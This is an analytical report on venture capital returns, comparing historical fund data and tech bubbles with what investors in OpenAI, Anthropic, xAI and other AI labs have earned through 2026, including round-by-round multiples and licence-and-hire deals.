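The median venture fund did worse than the stock market even though the average fund beat it. In the 2015 data, the median PME was 0.87. The average fund beat the S&P 500 by about 2 percentage points a year, while the median fund trailed it by almost 3. When funds are weighted by size, the average advantage was about half a point a year.

The average venture return depends on the best funds, much as a fund's return depends on its best companies. Harris and colleagues grouped funds by starting year, from 1994 to 2010, and divided each year's funds into quarters by performance. The top quarter had an average PME of 3.29 and the bottom quarter 0.45. An investor who put equal amounts into all four quarters would have had a PME of 1.46, but 0.85 without the top quarter.

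Returns for more recent funds also vary widely. Among venture funds from 2017 that use Carta, a software company, the median multiple was 1.76x and the top tenth had multiples of at least 3.52x, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Portion of New VC funds with $100M+ in Commitments Holds Steady* (2026).

The average fund return is a fair guide only for an investor who can get into the best funds as easily as anyone else. If good managers keep performing well and turn away new money, most investors should expect less than the average.

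There is evidence that good fund managers stay good. In the 2023 study, Harris and colleagues found that when a manager's previous fund ended up in the top quarter, the next one did too 45 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Funds that followed a top-quarter fund had an average PME of 2.22, compared with 0.75 for those that followed a bottom-quarter fund.

Investors can't use this ranking, because managers usually raise their next fund three to five years into the current one, or sooner, before its final results are known. Among funds started after 2000, those whose predecessor ranked in the top quarter at the time of fundraising had an average PME of 1.37, compared with 1.05 for those whose predecessor ranked in the bottom quarter. That difference is still useful, but managers' first funds averaged 1.45 over the same period, so insisting on a track record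 would not have helped.

The signal is weaker partly because early rankings change and partly because managers seldom seek new money while their current fund looks bad. Skill may not explain all of the persistence, since two funds from one manager can own the same company. Harris and colleagues therefore also compared each fund with the one its manager raised two funds earlier, where such overlap is less likely, and still found persistence among venture funds.

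A manager with a large paper gain on Anthropic may well rank near the top in 2026 but could slip in the rankings before the fund sells its shares.

### When a technology succeeds and its investors don't

Many people who correctly believed in 2000 that the internet would transform the economy still lost money. The Nasdaq index took fifteen years to return to its March 2000 peak. Amazon became one of the most successful companies in history, but its shares fell by more than 90 percent from their 1999 high, and someone who bought at that high needed about ten years to break even.

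Venture investors had a better chance of buying the winners cheaply. Google raised its first venture money in 1999. According to Venture Unlocked, it listed in 2004 at roughly $23 billion, which people called expensive. Even though they could invest in companies like Google, funds started in 1999 trailed the stock market by 25 percent on average, because a handful of excellent investments couldn't make up for the prices paid for the rest.

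British railways in the 1840s are a closer parallel to frontier AI labs in one respect, because they needed enormous amounts of capital before they earned anything. At the peak in 1847, railway building took around 7 percent of Britain's national income. Between 1845 and 1850, railway shares lost about two thirds of their value. The lines were useful, and many still carry trains, but there were too many for the traffic. Shareholders had often paid only a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments, so they had to keep paying as prices fell.

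*Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) argues that these investors could have seen from reliable figures available at the time that demand would be too low to produce the profits they expected. They ignored those figures for several years, until the lines opened.

More generally, innovators rarely keep much of the value they create. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators in US nonfarm business kept about 2.2 percent of that value between 1948 and 2001, counting only profits above a normal return on capital. Rivals copied the innovations, prices fell and customers got most of the benefit.

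In the earlier example of an investor who owned both OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs had to earn roughly $220 billion a year for a 15 percent return. If all of that were extra profit, and the labs kept Nordhaus's 2.2 percent of the value AI created, AI would have to create $10 trillion of value a year, nearly a tenth of the world's output. The true requirement would be lower, because part of the $220 billion would be a normal return on the labs' capital. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over the whole economy, and some companies keep a far larger share. The calculation still shows why a forecast of AI's value to the economy can't be used as a forecast of the labs' profits.

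### A boom and bust without foolish investors

Share prices can rise and then collapse during a technological revolution even if investors judge the evidence correctly throughout. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2009) shows how this can happen, building on the idea that uncertainty about growth raises share prices.

In their model, a new technology starts on a small scale, and nobody knows how productive it is. Its failure would barely affect the economy, so investors can diversify the risk away and don't demand much extra return. Good news then pushes share prices up, but it also makes the whole economy more likely to adopt the technology. After that, a disappointment would hurt almost everyone at once. The risk, once specific to a few companies, has become market risk, and investors demand a higher return for bearing it.

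The Gordon growth formula shows the effect on a share price. Suppose a share will pay a $1 dividend next year, and investors require an 8 percent annual return and expect the dividend to grow 4 percent a year. The share is worth $25. As the technology spreads, expected growth rises to 5 percent, but the required return rises to 10 percent. The share is now worth $20, a fall of 20 percent even though expected growth rose.

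Pastor and Veronesi found support for the model in American railroads before the Civil War and in internet companies from 1992 to 2005. In their account, the peak is obvious afterward, but nobody could have predicted it. This conflicts with Odlyzko's reading of the British boom, though they may simply be describing different episodes. The finding that venture funds did worse after large inflows fits Odlyzko's reading somewhat better, because investors could see the inflows at the time. But the same pattern could appear without any mistake by investors if they were willing to accept lower returns in those years.

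The dispute has limited relevance for someone deciding whether to buy. Investors who paid the highest prices did badly whichever explanation is right, and they receive no compensation afterward even if the market is rational.

### SoftBank's Vision Fund

The average venture fund in the 2023 study raised $251 million, so the returns in that study are weak evidence about investments of several billion dollars in one private company. SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which began in 2017 with $98.6 billion of commitments, is a much closer match for the AI rounds.

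By June 2026, the fund had invested $87.8 billion and had a gain of $29.1 billion before fees and taxes, according to SoftBank (2026). It had distributed $71.1 billion, some of it borrowed money. Its investors had 1.28 times what they paid in, counting distributions and remaining holdings. Even if the average dollar was invested for only four years, that is a return of about 6 percent a year. The S&P 500 rose to more than 2.5 times its mid-2017 level by the end of 2025, so the fund's PME is almost certainly below 1.

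The fund held stakes in some large winners, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But it bought many of its companies late and at high prices, which limited how much the winners could make up for the failures.

The best-known failure was the office-rental company WeWork. *Beyond WeWork* (Lee, 2023) recounts how SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, overrode his own staff's objections to invest billions, at a valuation that reached $47 billion in early 2019. When WeWork tried to list a few months later, public investors balked at its losses and conflicts of interest. SoftBank provided a $9.5 billion rescue package, but WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023.

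Business Insider (2023) puts SoftBank's total loss on WeWork at $14.4 billion. The Vision Fund bore only part of this, because SoftBank also invested its own money. To make up the whole loss, an investor would need a separate $7.2 billion stake to triple in value, and companies that can take that much investment have less room to grow.

The finance professor Aswath Damodaran made a criticism similar to Lee's, saying that venture capital is supposed to consist of small bets and that Son "made it huge." Kirk Boodry, an analyst at Astris Advisory, also blamed the size of the investments. He argued that SoftBank's own money had pushed up WeWork's valuation, so the rising price was poor evidence that the company was doing well. SoftBank also put in more money after WeWork's failed listing, which was the kind of cheap, informative test that should make an investor stop.

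The second Vision Fund, which SoftBank financed largely itself, shows that one successful investment can outweigh heavy losses even in a fund this large. It had a cumulative loss of $20.7 billion in September 2023, according to SoftBank's *Earnings Results for Q2 FY2023* (2023), and a cumulative gain of $20.5 billion in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that it recorded $42.1 billion of gains on OpenAI in the year to March 2026. Without those gains, the fund would still have had a loss of more than $20 billion. The second fund is therefore an example of premise 2 working, as long as OpenAI's valuation holds.

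SoftBank's Vision Fund business as a whole lost another ¥81.6 billion (about $0.5 billion) in the quarter to September 2026, according to 金融界's *AI豪赌遭反噬！数据中心项目减记及科技股持仓走软拖累下 软银(SFTBY.US)Q2巨亏71亿美元* (2026). Analysts had expected a profit of ¥222 billion.

### How AI labs differ from earlier bets

The strongest reason to expect better results from AI labs is their revenue, since many internet companies of 1999 had hardly any. Venture Unlocked reports that Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $1 billion to $47 billion in roughly fifteen months, so an investor in 2026 was buying a business that already had large sales. A complete loss is therefore less likely than it was for a typical internet startup. Revenue gives less protection against a poor return. The railways also had paying customers, but their shareholders still lost most of their money.

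The labs need far more capital than any earlier venture-backed companies. The 1,408 funds in the 2023 study, which started over 32 years, raised about $350 billion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, more than 60 percent of that total, without adjusting for inflation. If large inflows lower returns by raising the prices investors pay, as they seem to have done around 2000, the effect should be at least as strong for the labs. The effect should be weaker if inflows lower returns mainly by funding hundreds of weak startups, because most of the new money went to a few companies with real sales.

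The findings on good managers probably apply least to frontier AI labs. A seed investor who hears about a company first, or whom a founder prefers, can buy a stake that other investors can't. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had hundreds of investors, so investing in a lab at all distinguished a manager much less than investing early and at a low price.

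## What investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have earned

At Anthropic's listing price of $83 a share, shares from its first funding round in 2021 were worth 323 times what investors had paid. Shares from its last private round, six months before it listed on 19 November 2026, were worth 1.4 times their cost. Nearly all of these gains were still unrealized. OpenAI's investors can estimate their gains only from private valuations. xAI's investors now own shares in SpaceX, which have a market price, but that price mostly reflects a business other than xAI.

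### Returns by round

Each Anthropic multiple in the table is $83 divided by the price per share that Forge Global lists for the round, adjusted for the later share split, so it already accounts for dilution. The OpenAI and xAI figures are rougher because they are based on valuations, and several are upper limits.

| Round | Raised | Post-money valuation | Latest value used | Multiple | Kind of gain |
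|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2021 | $125 million | $623 million | $83 a share, November 2026 | 323x | Quoted shares |
| Anthropic, October 2021 | $982 million | $4.0 billion | Same | 74x | Quoted shares |
| FTX's part of that round | $500 million | $4.0 billion | Sales in 2024 | 2.7x | Cash received |
| Anthropic, May 2023 | $446 million | $4.6 billion | $83 a share | 74x | Quoted shares |
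| Anthropic, October 2023 | $1.05 billion | $14.6 billion | Same | 28x | Quoted shares |
| Anthropic, March 2024 | $270 million | $18.4 billion | Same | 28x to 31x | Quoted shares |
| Anthropic, November 2024 (Amazon) | $2.8 billion | $41.1 billion | Same | 15x to 16x | Quoted shares |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Same | 14.8x | Quoted shares |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Same | 5.9x | Quoted shares |
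| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Same | 3.2x | Quoted shares |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Same | 1.4x | Quoted shares |
| OpenAI, Microsoft's stake from 2019 | About $13 billion | Various | Microsoft's figure, October 2025 | About 10x | Private valuation |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | March 2026 round | At most 2.4x | Private valuation |
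| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Same round | 1.0x | Private valuation |
| xAI, December 2024 | $6 billion | About $50 billion | SpaceX listing, June 2026 | At most 4.4x | Quoted shares |
| xAI, January 2026 | $20 billion | About $230 billion | Same | At most 1.5x | Quoted shares |

Forge Global dates Anthropic's second round to February 2023, but that date probably comes from a later filing, since FTX had invested in 2021 and was bankrupt by the end of 2022. The investors of May 2023 paid the same price per share as FTX, and they had learned a good deal by waiting nineteen months, because by then they could try Claude.

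Very little of the money earned the highest multiples. Investors put about $118 billion into Anthropic's private rounds, and at $83 a share their stock was worth roughly $750 billion, or 6.3x. But three quarters of the money bought shares at the full price in February and May 2026, and that money had only doubled. The remaining quarter had grown to about 19x. Most of the money arrived after the price had risen, as it did with the venture funds of the late 1990s.

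### Why a 24-fold rise in valuation became 15x

Anthropic's valuation rose 24-fold between its March 2025 round and its listing. The venture firm Notable Capital invested in that round but had a paper return of only about 15x, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026).

Dilution explains the whole gap. With the valuation up 24.4x and the share price up 14.8x, the number of shares must have grown by 65 percent. Adjusted for the split, it went from about 11.0 billion to about 18.1 billion. Forge Global's share counts and the terms of the listing show roughly where the extra 7.1 billion came from:

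| Source of new shares | Shares | Part of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Three private rounds, at or near the full price | 3.0 billion | 43% |
| Shares at much lower prices, probably from converted notes | 2.0 billion | 28% |
| Public offering and sale to suppliers | 1.4 billion | 20% |
| Everything else, including awards to staff | 0.7 billion | 9% |

The last row is the least certain because the $1.5 trillion figure is rounded. The shares sold at the lowest prices diluted existing shareholders the most per dollar raised.

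Press reports also give very different valuations for the same share price. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) values the company at around $1.1 trillion with the shares at $85. That figure leaves out shares that Anthropic has promised but not issued, which include about 1.8 billion employee stock options and 1.1 billion other awards (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). Dividing $1.1 trillion by $61.5 billion gives 18x. This looks closer to what investors earned, but it mixes two ways of counting shares, because private valuations normally include promised shares.

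### What named investors paid and hold

Several Anthropic investors have had their costs and stakes reported, usually by people familiar with them and not by the firms themselves.

| Investor | Money invested | Value of stake | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound Ventures | About $435 million | About $7 billion | 16x |
| Menlo Ventures | Not reported | About $25 billion | Over 10x |
| Amazon | At least $13 billion | About $165 billion | Roughly 13x |
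| Lightspeed | Over $3.5 billion | About $25 billion | About 7x |
| Iconiq | Over $6 billion | Over $26 billion | About 4x |
| GIC | Over $4.5 billion | About 1% of the company | Roughly 2x to 3x |
| Sequoia | $3 billion | About 1% of the company | 1.4x to 3.2x |
| Google | Total unclear | About $150 billion | Unclear |

Sound Ventures invested $35 million in Anthropic in 2023 and the other $400 million in later rounds (John, 2026, *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake*). The $7 billion figure is based on the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic was aiming for, so the stake was worth about $7.5 billion at $83. If the firm kept its first shares, they made up about a third of that value but only 8 percent of the cost.

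*Anthropic ends its first week worth $1.6tn as VCs count $25bn stakes* (Dina, 2026) reports that Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock at the listing price. Menlo paid less for its stake and was one of four venture firms whose holdings were worth more than ten times their cost. The others were Spark Capital, Factorial Funds and Sound. Lightspeed led the March 2025 round, and shares from that round had reached 14.8 times their cost, but it then bought more at a $183 billion valuation, which lowered its overall multiple to about 7x. Spark led the May 2023 round. Its first shares were worth 74 times their cost, though its overall multiple is probably lower.

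Sequoia's $3 billion investment was worth between $4.2 billion and $9.6 billion at $83 a share, depending on how much it bought in each of the two 2026 rounds. Forge Global lists the firm only in those rounds, and nobody who paid those prices had made more than 3.2x. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO prices today as SoftBank’s Son calls missing it a ‘mistake’*, reports that the $3 billion bought a stake of about 1 percent, which would be worth $15 billion, or 5x, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That percentage must be rounded up generously or based on a smaller share count.

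Faisal's headline, that three investors made 15x, contains a similar mistake. Only Notable bought at the $61.5 billion valuation. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the Scottish firm Baillie Gifford first invested in September 2025, so neither can have made more than 5.9x at the listing price.

Amazon and Google have the largest stakes in Anthropic, which Quiroz-Gutierrez values at $316 billion combined. Splitting that in proportion to their holdings of 14.6 and 13.4 percent gives Amazon about $165 billion. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, which implies a multiple of about 13x on that amount. The true multiple is higher if some of the money went into notes that had not yet become shares. Google has committed up to $40 billion but has not paid all of it. It bought $10 billion of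 its stake at the listing price, so that part had earned nothing.

Most investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have done well. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a PitchBook count of more than 400 venture investors in Anthropic, and many of them must have joined in the last two rounds.

### FTX's stake

The only large investor in the table with a complete cash return is FTX, the crypto exchange that went bankrupt in 2022. It put $500 million into Anthropic through its sister firm, Alameda Research, when the lab had about 40 staff and no product. It received 44.5 million shares, according to 虎嗅网's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026). The managers of its bankruptcy estate later sold the shares in two lots for about $1.336 billion.

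That was 2.7x in roughly two and a half years, or close to 50 percent a year. At $83, the same shares would have been worth $37 billion, or 74x.

The buyers included the trading firm Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer. The estate got an average of $30 a share, exactly what Google paid for new shares in October 2023 and what most buyers paid in March 2024. The managers therefore sold at the going rate, not at the fire-sale prices that Grigera Naón (2026) describes in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. The buyers' 28x return came from the rise in the shares' value after the sale.

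EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) overstates what the estate gave up by selling its shares. It multiplies FTX's 7.84 percent holding in 2024 by a $1.5 trillion valuation and leaves out later dilution. By the time Anthropic listed, those shares were about 2.5 percent of the company, so the $117.6 billion estimate is more than three times too high.

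FTX is a clear case of premise 5 failing. It had bought into the right company at a very low price, but its creditors needed cash and had little reason in 2024 to leave more than a billion dollars in one unlisted company.

### What investors doubted at the time

The purchases that look best now made some people uneasy at the time. Notable put roughly 10 percent of the US part of its fund into Anthropic's March 2025 round. Faisal, drawing on TechCrunch reporting, says many of the firm's backers were perplexed. The valuation was by far the highest Notable had paid in 25 years. Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and DeepSeek had released its cheap R1 model weeks earlier.

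Notable's partners had two main reasons for going ahead. They had seen developers use Claude about 70 percent of the time, a reversal from the year before, and they believed that companies would always want closed, American models for their most important work. Anyone could have checked the usage evidence, but the belief about closed models was a forecast, and the growth of open-weight models since then hasn't settled it. The investment took a tenth of the US part of the fund. At 15x, it returned one and a half times that whole part, even if every other investment in it fails.

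GIC studied Anthropic throughout 2024 and invested only after its head of technology investments met the lab's finance chief in early 2025 and saw business customers adopting newer models. Baillie Gifford took nearly two years to invest. By the time both had bought, the shares cost two and a half times as much as in March 2025. Anthropic had strong revenue by then, so both investors accepted a lower multiple in return for less risk. We can't tell from one company's history whether the lower risk justified the lower return.

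Bessemer's investors warned in 2024 that they could lose everything. SoftBank's Masayoshi Son passed on Anthropic in 2023, when it had barely any revenue, and now calls that a mistake. The outcome alone doesn't prove that his decision was a bad one. We also hear about these doubts because Anthropic succeeded. Investors in failed labs presumably wrote confident memos too, but journalists have less reason to ask for them.

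### OpenAI's private valuations

Khosla Ventures and the foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman were among OpenAI's first outside investors in 2019. Khosla reportedly invested $50 million at a valuation of around $1 billion. OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion is 852 times that, but Khosla's multiple must be far lower. It can't be calculated because too little is known about dilution and how OpenAI converted the old capped stakes into shares. If Khosla kept 13 percent of its original percentage, as the buyers in Anthropic's first round did, it would have made about 114x, close to the 100x cap OpenAI originally set.

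When OpenAI dropped its cap on investor returns in October 2025, Microsoft said it held about 27 percent of the company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion since 2019, so the stake was worth around 10 times that on paper. At the price of the March 2026 round, it would be worth at most $197 billion, or about 15 times the commitment. These multiples exclude whatever Microsoft earns from selling computing power to OpenAI.

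SoftBank led the $40 billion round of March 2025, which valued OpenAI at $300 billion. A year later, new investors put in $122 billion at $687.69 a share, according to Forge Global. That round valued the company at $730 billion before the new money, so shares bought in March 2025 were worth at most 2.4 times their purchase price. SoftBank had a similar multiple, 2.3x, on the money it had invested by the end of 2025, but its later purchases lowered its overall multiple to about 1.8x.

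In March 2025 an investor could have bought shares in either Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's had returned 14.8x by its listing, and OpenAI's had returned at most 2.4x by its latest completed round. Both labs grew very quickly, but OpenAI's March 2025 price already reflected much more of that growth.

No funding round has closed since investors bought into OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion. The reported round at $1.25 trillion would value their stakes at no more than 1.5 times what they paid. With no listing in 2026, every gain on OpenAI shares still depends on what the next private investor agrees to pay.

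### xAI's shareholders after two mergers

Investors who bought into xAI in December 2024, at a valuation of about $50 billion, have since been through two mergers. In March 2025 xAI took over X, Elon Musk's social network, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. The owners of X received 29 percent of the combined company. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, exchanging 0.1433 of its own shares for each xAI share. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

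xAI's valuation had risen fivefold in fourteen months, but the buyers of December 2024 had made at most 3.2x, largely because they now shared the company with X's owners. Nor did an outside buyer set the $250 billion price. Musk ran both companies.

SpaceX listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and raised $75 billion, John reports. Excluding the new money, the company was worth 1.36 times the value implied by the merger. An investor who bought into xAI in January 2026 therefore held shares worth at most 1.5 times their investment at the listing price.

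SpaceX shares listed at roughly $135 and have since traded between $104.83 and $225.64. The January buyer's multiple was therefore at most about 2.5x at the peak and 1.1x at the low.

This can only loosely be called a return on a frontier lab, because xAI made up a fifth of the combined company at the merger and the rest was mainly rockets and satellites. Some of the income from xAI's old data centers comes from a rival, Anthropic. According to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites CNBC's reading of the SpaceX prospectus, Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at Colossus 1 in Memphis. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

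### Two weeks of trading

Anthropic's first trade was at $111.50, and the shares closed their first day at $97.17. By Thanksgiving, a week after the listing, they had fallen below $83, and they then rose to a new high of $123.20, according to Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*. The table shows what that did to the multiples of five buyers:

| Share price | Bought March 2025 | Bought February 2026 | Bought May 2026 | Bought in the offering | Bought at the first trade |
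|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer price) | 14.8x | 3.2x | 1.41x | 1.00x | 0.74x |
| $88.91 (close, 20 November) | 15.9x | 3.4x | 1.51x | 1.07x | 0.80x |
| $97.17 (close, 19 November) | 17.3x | 3.7x | 1.65x | 1.17x | 0.87x |
| $123.20 (high by 4 December) | 22.0x | 4.8x | 2.09x | 1.48x | 1.10x |

Depending on the date, early buyers have a larger or smaller version of a very large gain, while anyone who bought at the first trade may have no gain. Lightspeed's stake would have been worth $25 billion at a share price of $83 and about $37 billion at $123.20. The difference is more than three times what the firm had invested.

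### Who could sell, and who did

Companies that list usually make employees and early investors sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell their shares for a set period, often six months. *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about* (Tully, 2026) reports that Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies listings, called Anthropic unique in having so many shares with no lock-up. Their owners could sell at the market price from the first day. Ritter contrasts this with SpaceX. Many former xAI shareholders were therefore probably unable to sell when SpaceX's share price peaked.

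Amazon's and Google's non-voting Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's filing. The lack of a vote should therefore not reduce the price either company can get for them.

Investors received very little of the money from the offering. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, says existing shareholders received about $2 billion and nearly everything else went to Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that each of the seven founders sold about $280 million of shares, or about $1.96 billion in total, so the founders received practically all of the $2 billion and the venture firms almost none. Dina reports that early staff sold $25 billion of stock.

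The venture firms Sequoia, Iconiq, Lightspeed, Accel and Altimeter were in no hurry to sell and planned to buy billions of dollars more in the offering. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* describes the same reluctance. GIC also intended to stay invested, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

Apart from taxes and any limits on selling, an investor who keeps shares worth $83 is making the same bet as one who buys them at $83. The earlier 15x return doesn't improve that bet. A firm that keeps its shares is relying on premise 1 again, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

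Matt Murphy of Menlo said the firm had delivered more than $1 billion each in returns to more than five of its investors. It isn't clear how much of that was cash, since Menlo still held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock at the listing. Large companies can report gains on their shares as profit long before they sell them. Amazon wrote up its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to a company filing quoted in Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

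A market price is better evidence than a private valuation, because thousands of people trade at it every day. But Anthropic's offering covered only about 9 percent of its issued shares. If several holders each tried to sell a $25 billion stake at once, they would probably get less than the quoted price.

### How very large listings have done after a year

Eleven of the 15 largest US listings since 2006 were trading below their offer price a year later, according to Motley Fool figures that Terrats cites. Terrats is fairly hopeful about Anthropic and runs a company that builds products on Claude, so he had no obvious reason to choose a discouraging statistic.

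If each listing had an even chance of rising or falling, the chance of 11 or more out of 15 falling would be about 6 percent. The result is suggestive, but the sample is small, and some of those companies listed in the same bad markets. The count also ignores the size of the moves, and four large gains could outweigh eleven modest losses, as they can in a venture portfolio.

Ritter points out that SpaceX and Anthropic were about ten times larger at listing than any earlier US company, so there are no close precedents. The previous record holder, the delivery company UPS, was 92 years old when it listed in 1999. Its shares rose 36 percent on the first day and fell 10 percent over the next six months.

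The strongest doubts concern the price. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that Anthropic must now grow into a valuation "that assumes it wins at absolutely everything." David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs called the listing a test of investors' gullibility. Both spoke before the shares had traded for two days, and neither the fall below $83 nor the later high of $123.20 shows whether they were right.

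If Anthropic's shares fell to half the offer price in their first year of trading, investors' returns would depend heavily on when they bought. A buyer from March 2025 would still have 7.4 times their investment, a buyer from February 2026 would have 1.6 times, and a buyer from May 2026 would have lost 30%.

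## The return on the whole group of labs, failures included

An investor who had put equal sums into eleven leading labs by the end of 2023 would have had roughly five to seven times the money by late November 2026, mostly on paper. Six of the eleven made no profit as a group, and Anthropic accounted for between 38 and 49 percent of the total.

### Choosing the labs without hindsight

A list of important labs drawn up today would tend to favor the ones that succeeded. A fairer test selects labs by a rule that an investor could have applied at a fixed past date. This section includes every company that had raised at least $100 million to train general-purpose models by the end of 2023.

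Eight labs besides OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI meet the rule: Inflection, Adept and Character.AI in the United States, Cohere in Toronto, Mistral in Paris, Stability AI in London, AI21 in Tel Aviv and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Most of them qualify easily. Adept had raised $415 million by March 2023, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, and Sacra reports that Character.AI raised $150 million that month in a single round.

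A few cases are less clear-cut. xAI had raised only about $135 million by December 2023. Stability AI is best known for generating images, though it also trained language models. Aleph Alpha announced a round of about half a billion dollars in November 2023, but most of that was research funding and orders. Its venture funding comes to about $126 million, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026).

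The American lab Imbue and several Chinese labs, such as Zhipu and MiniMax, also seem to meet the rule. The calculation excludes them because it is hard to establish what their early investors paid and what they now hold.

The hypothetical investor buys into the latest round each lab had priced by the end of 2023. This is generous about access, since very few people could invest in some of these rounds.

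### Licence-and-hire deals

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI each stopped competing independently at the frontier in 2024, when a large technology company hired the founders and many of the staff and paid to license the lab's models. In these unusual deals, the technology company did not buy the lab, which continued as a smaller business, and the lab's investors received some or all of the licence money.

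Microsoft made the first of these deals in March 2024 with Inflection, which had raised $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation less than a year earlier. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* breaks the $650 million payment into $620 million for a non-exclusive licence and roughly $30 million for Inflection's promise not to take legal action over the hiring. According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft had little interest in Inflection's products.

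Inflection's investors were due to receive either $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar invested. First-round investors were to get the higher amount, according to Fast Company Middle East. Greylock and Dragoneer were among those due $1.50, according to Hu and Varghese in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*.

Microsoft's $650 million looks too small to have funded these payouts. Inflection had raised more than $1.5 billion, so paying every investor even $1.10 on the dollar would have cost at least $1.65 billion, while Microsoft's payment covers only about 43 cents per dollar raised. Inflection also planned to put its remaining cash toward the payouts, and South China Morning Post reports that it was seeking a partial refund from its cloud provider, CoreWeave. Siegler suggests that much of the original investment came from Microsoft itself, perhaps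 as cloud credits. If so, Inflection had fewer outside investors to repay, and those in the last round probably got 1.1x.

Amazon's deal with Adept followed in June 2024. Adept needed more money to keep building foundation models and had explored selling itself to several companies, including Meta. Semafor reports that investors who had put in $414 million would roughly get their money back, while Adept itself received about $25 million and kept a third of its employees. Investors had last valued the company at $1 billion. An ordinary liquidation preference would also have returned about 1x in a sale at a low price.

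Character.AI's shareholders did much better. Google hired its two founders in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. According to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the $1 billion round of March 2023. That is a cash return of about 90 percent a year over seventeen months. Character.AI stopped developing its own models and switched to freely available ones. A year later, Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau reported in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* that the company was discussing a sale or a new round at a valuation above $1 billion.

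These deals kept investors from large losses, but they moved part of the price from shareholders to staff. A source told Fast Company Middle East that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was likely worth more than $1 billion once pay for the people it hired was included. On that estimate, more than a third of what Microsoft spent went to employees. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer also pays to keep key people, but it has to pay the shareholders to get the company. When a lab's most valuable asset is its researchers, the buyer can hire them without buying the shares.

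Regulators may also limit such deals. Semafor reports that the US Federal Trade Commission sent Amazon questions about Adept, amid concern that hiring a company's staff without buying the company avoids merger notification rules.

### The labs that shrank or merged

AI21 came closest to a complete loss. Its last completed round, in November 2023, valued it at $1.4 billion. The press widely reported a further $300 million from Google and Nvidia in 2025, but Calcalist's *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round* found that the money never arrived. Shareholders then looked for a buyer at $2 billion to $3 billion but found none at that price.

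In May 2026 AI21 laid off 110 of its 180 employees and stopped developing its Jamba language models. According to Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers*, the cloud company Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for the engineering team. AI21 denied that it had been sold and called the arrangement a commercial partnership. AI21 was still operating in November.

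The amount AI21's investors put in is uncertain. אורבך (2026), in *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים*, gives a total of $636 million, which seems to include the round that never closed. Without that round, the total is $336 million, and investors would recover about 27 cents on the dollar even if Nebius paid $90 million and AI21 passed all of it on to them.

Stability AI survived, but its early shareholders lost most of their money on paper. A new group of investors rescued it from financial trouble in 2024, and The Information expected the rescue to shrink earlier backers' stakes. Forge Global's *Stability AI IPO* reports that the rescuers bought about 3.17 million shares at $26.06, in a round that valued the company at $155 million. That works out at 5.96 million shares in total, so the rescuers took 53 percent and earlier shareholders kept 2.79 million shares.

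A later round of $76 million priced the shares at $59.29. The record companies Universal, Warner and Sony took part, according to The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA*. At that price the old shares are worth about $165 million, so investors who bought when the company was valued at $1 billion have at most 17 cents for each dollar they invested, unless they negotiated some compensation. The investors who rescued the company, less than two years later by most accounts, have shares worth 2.3 times what they paid.

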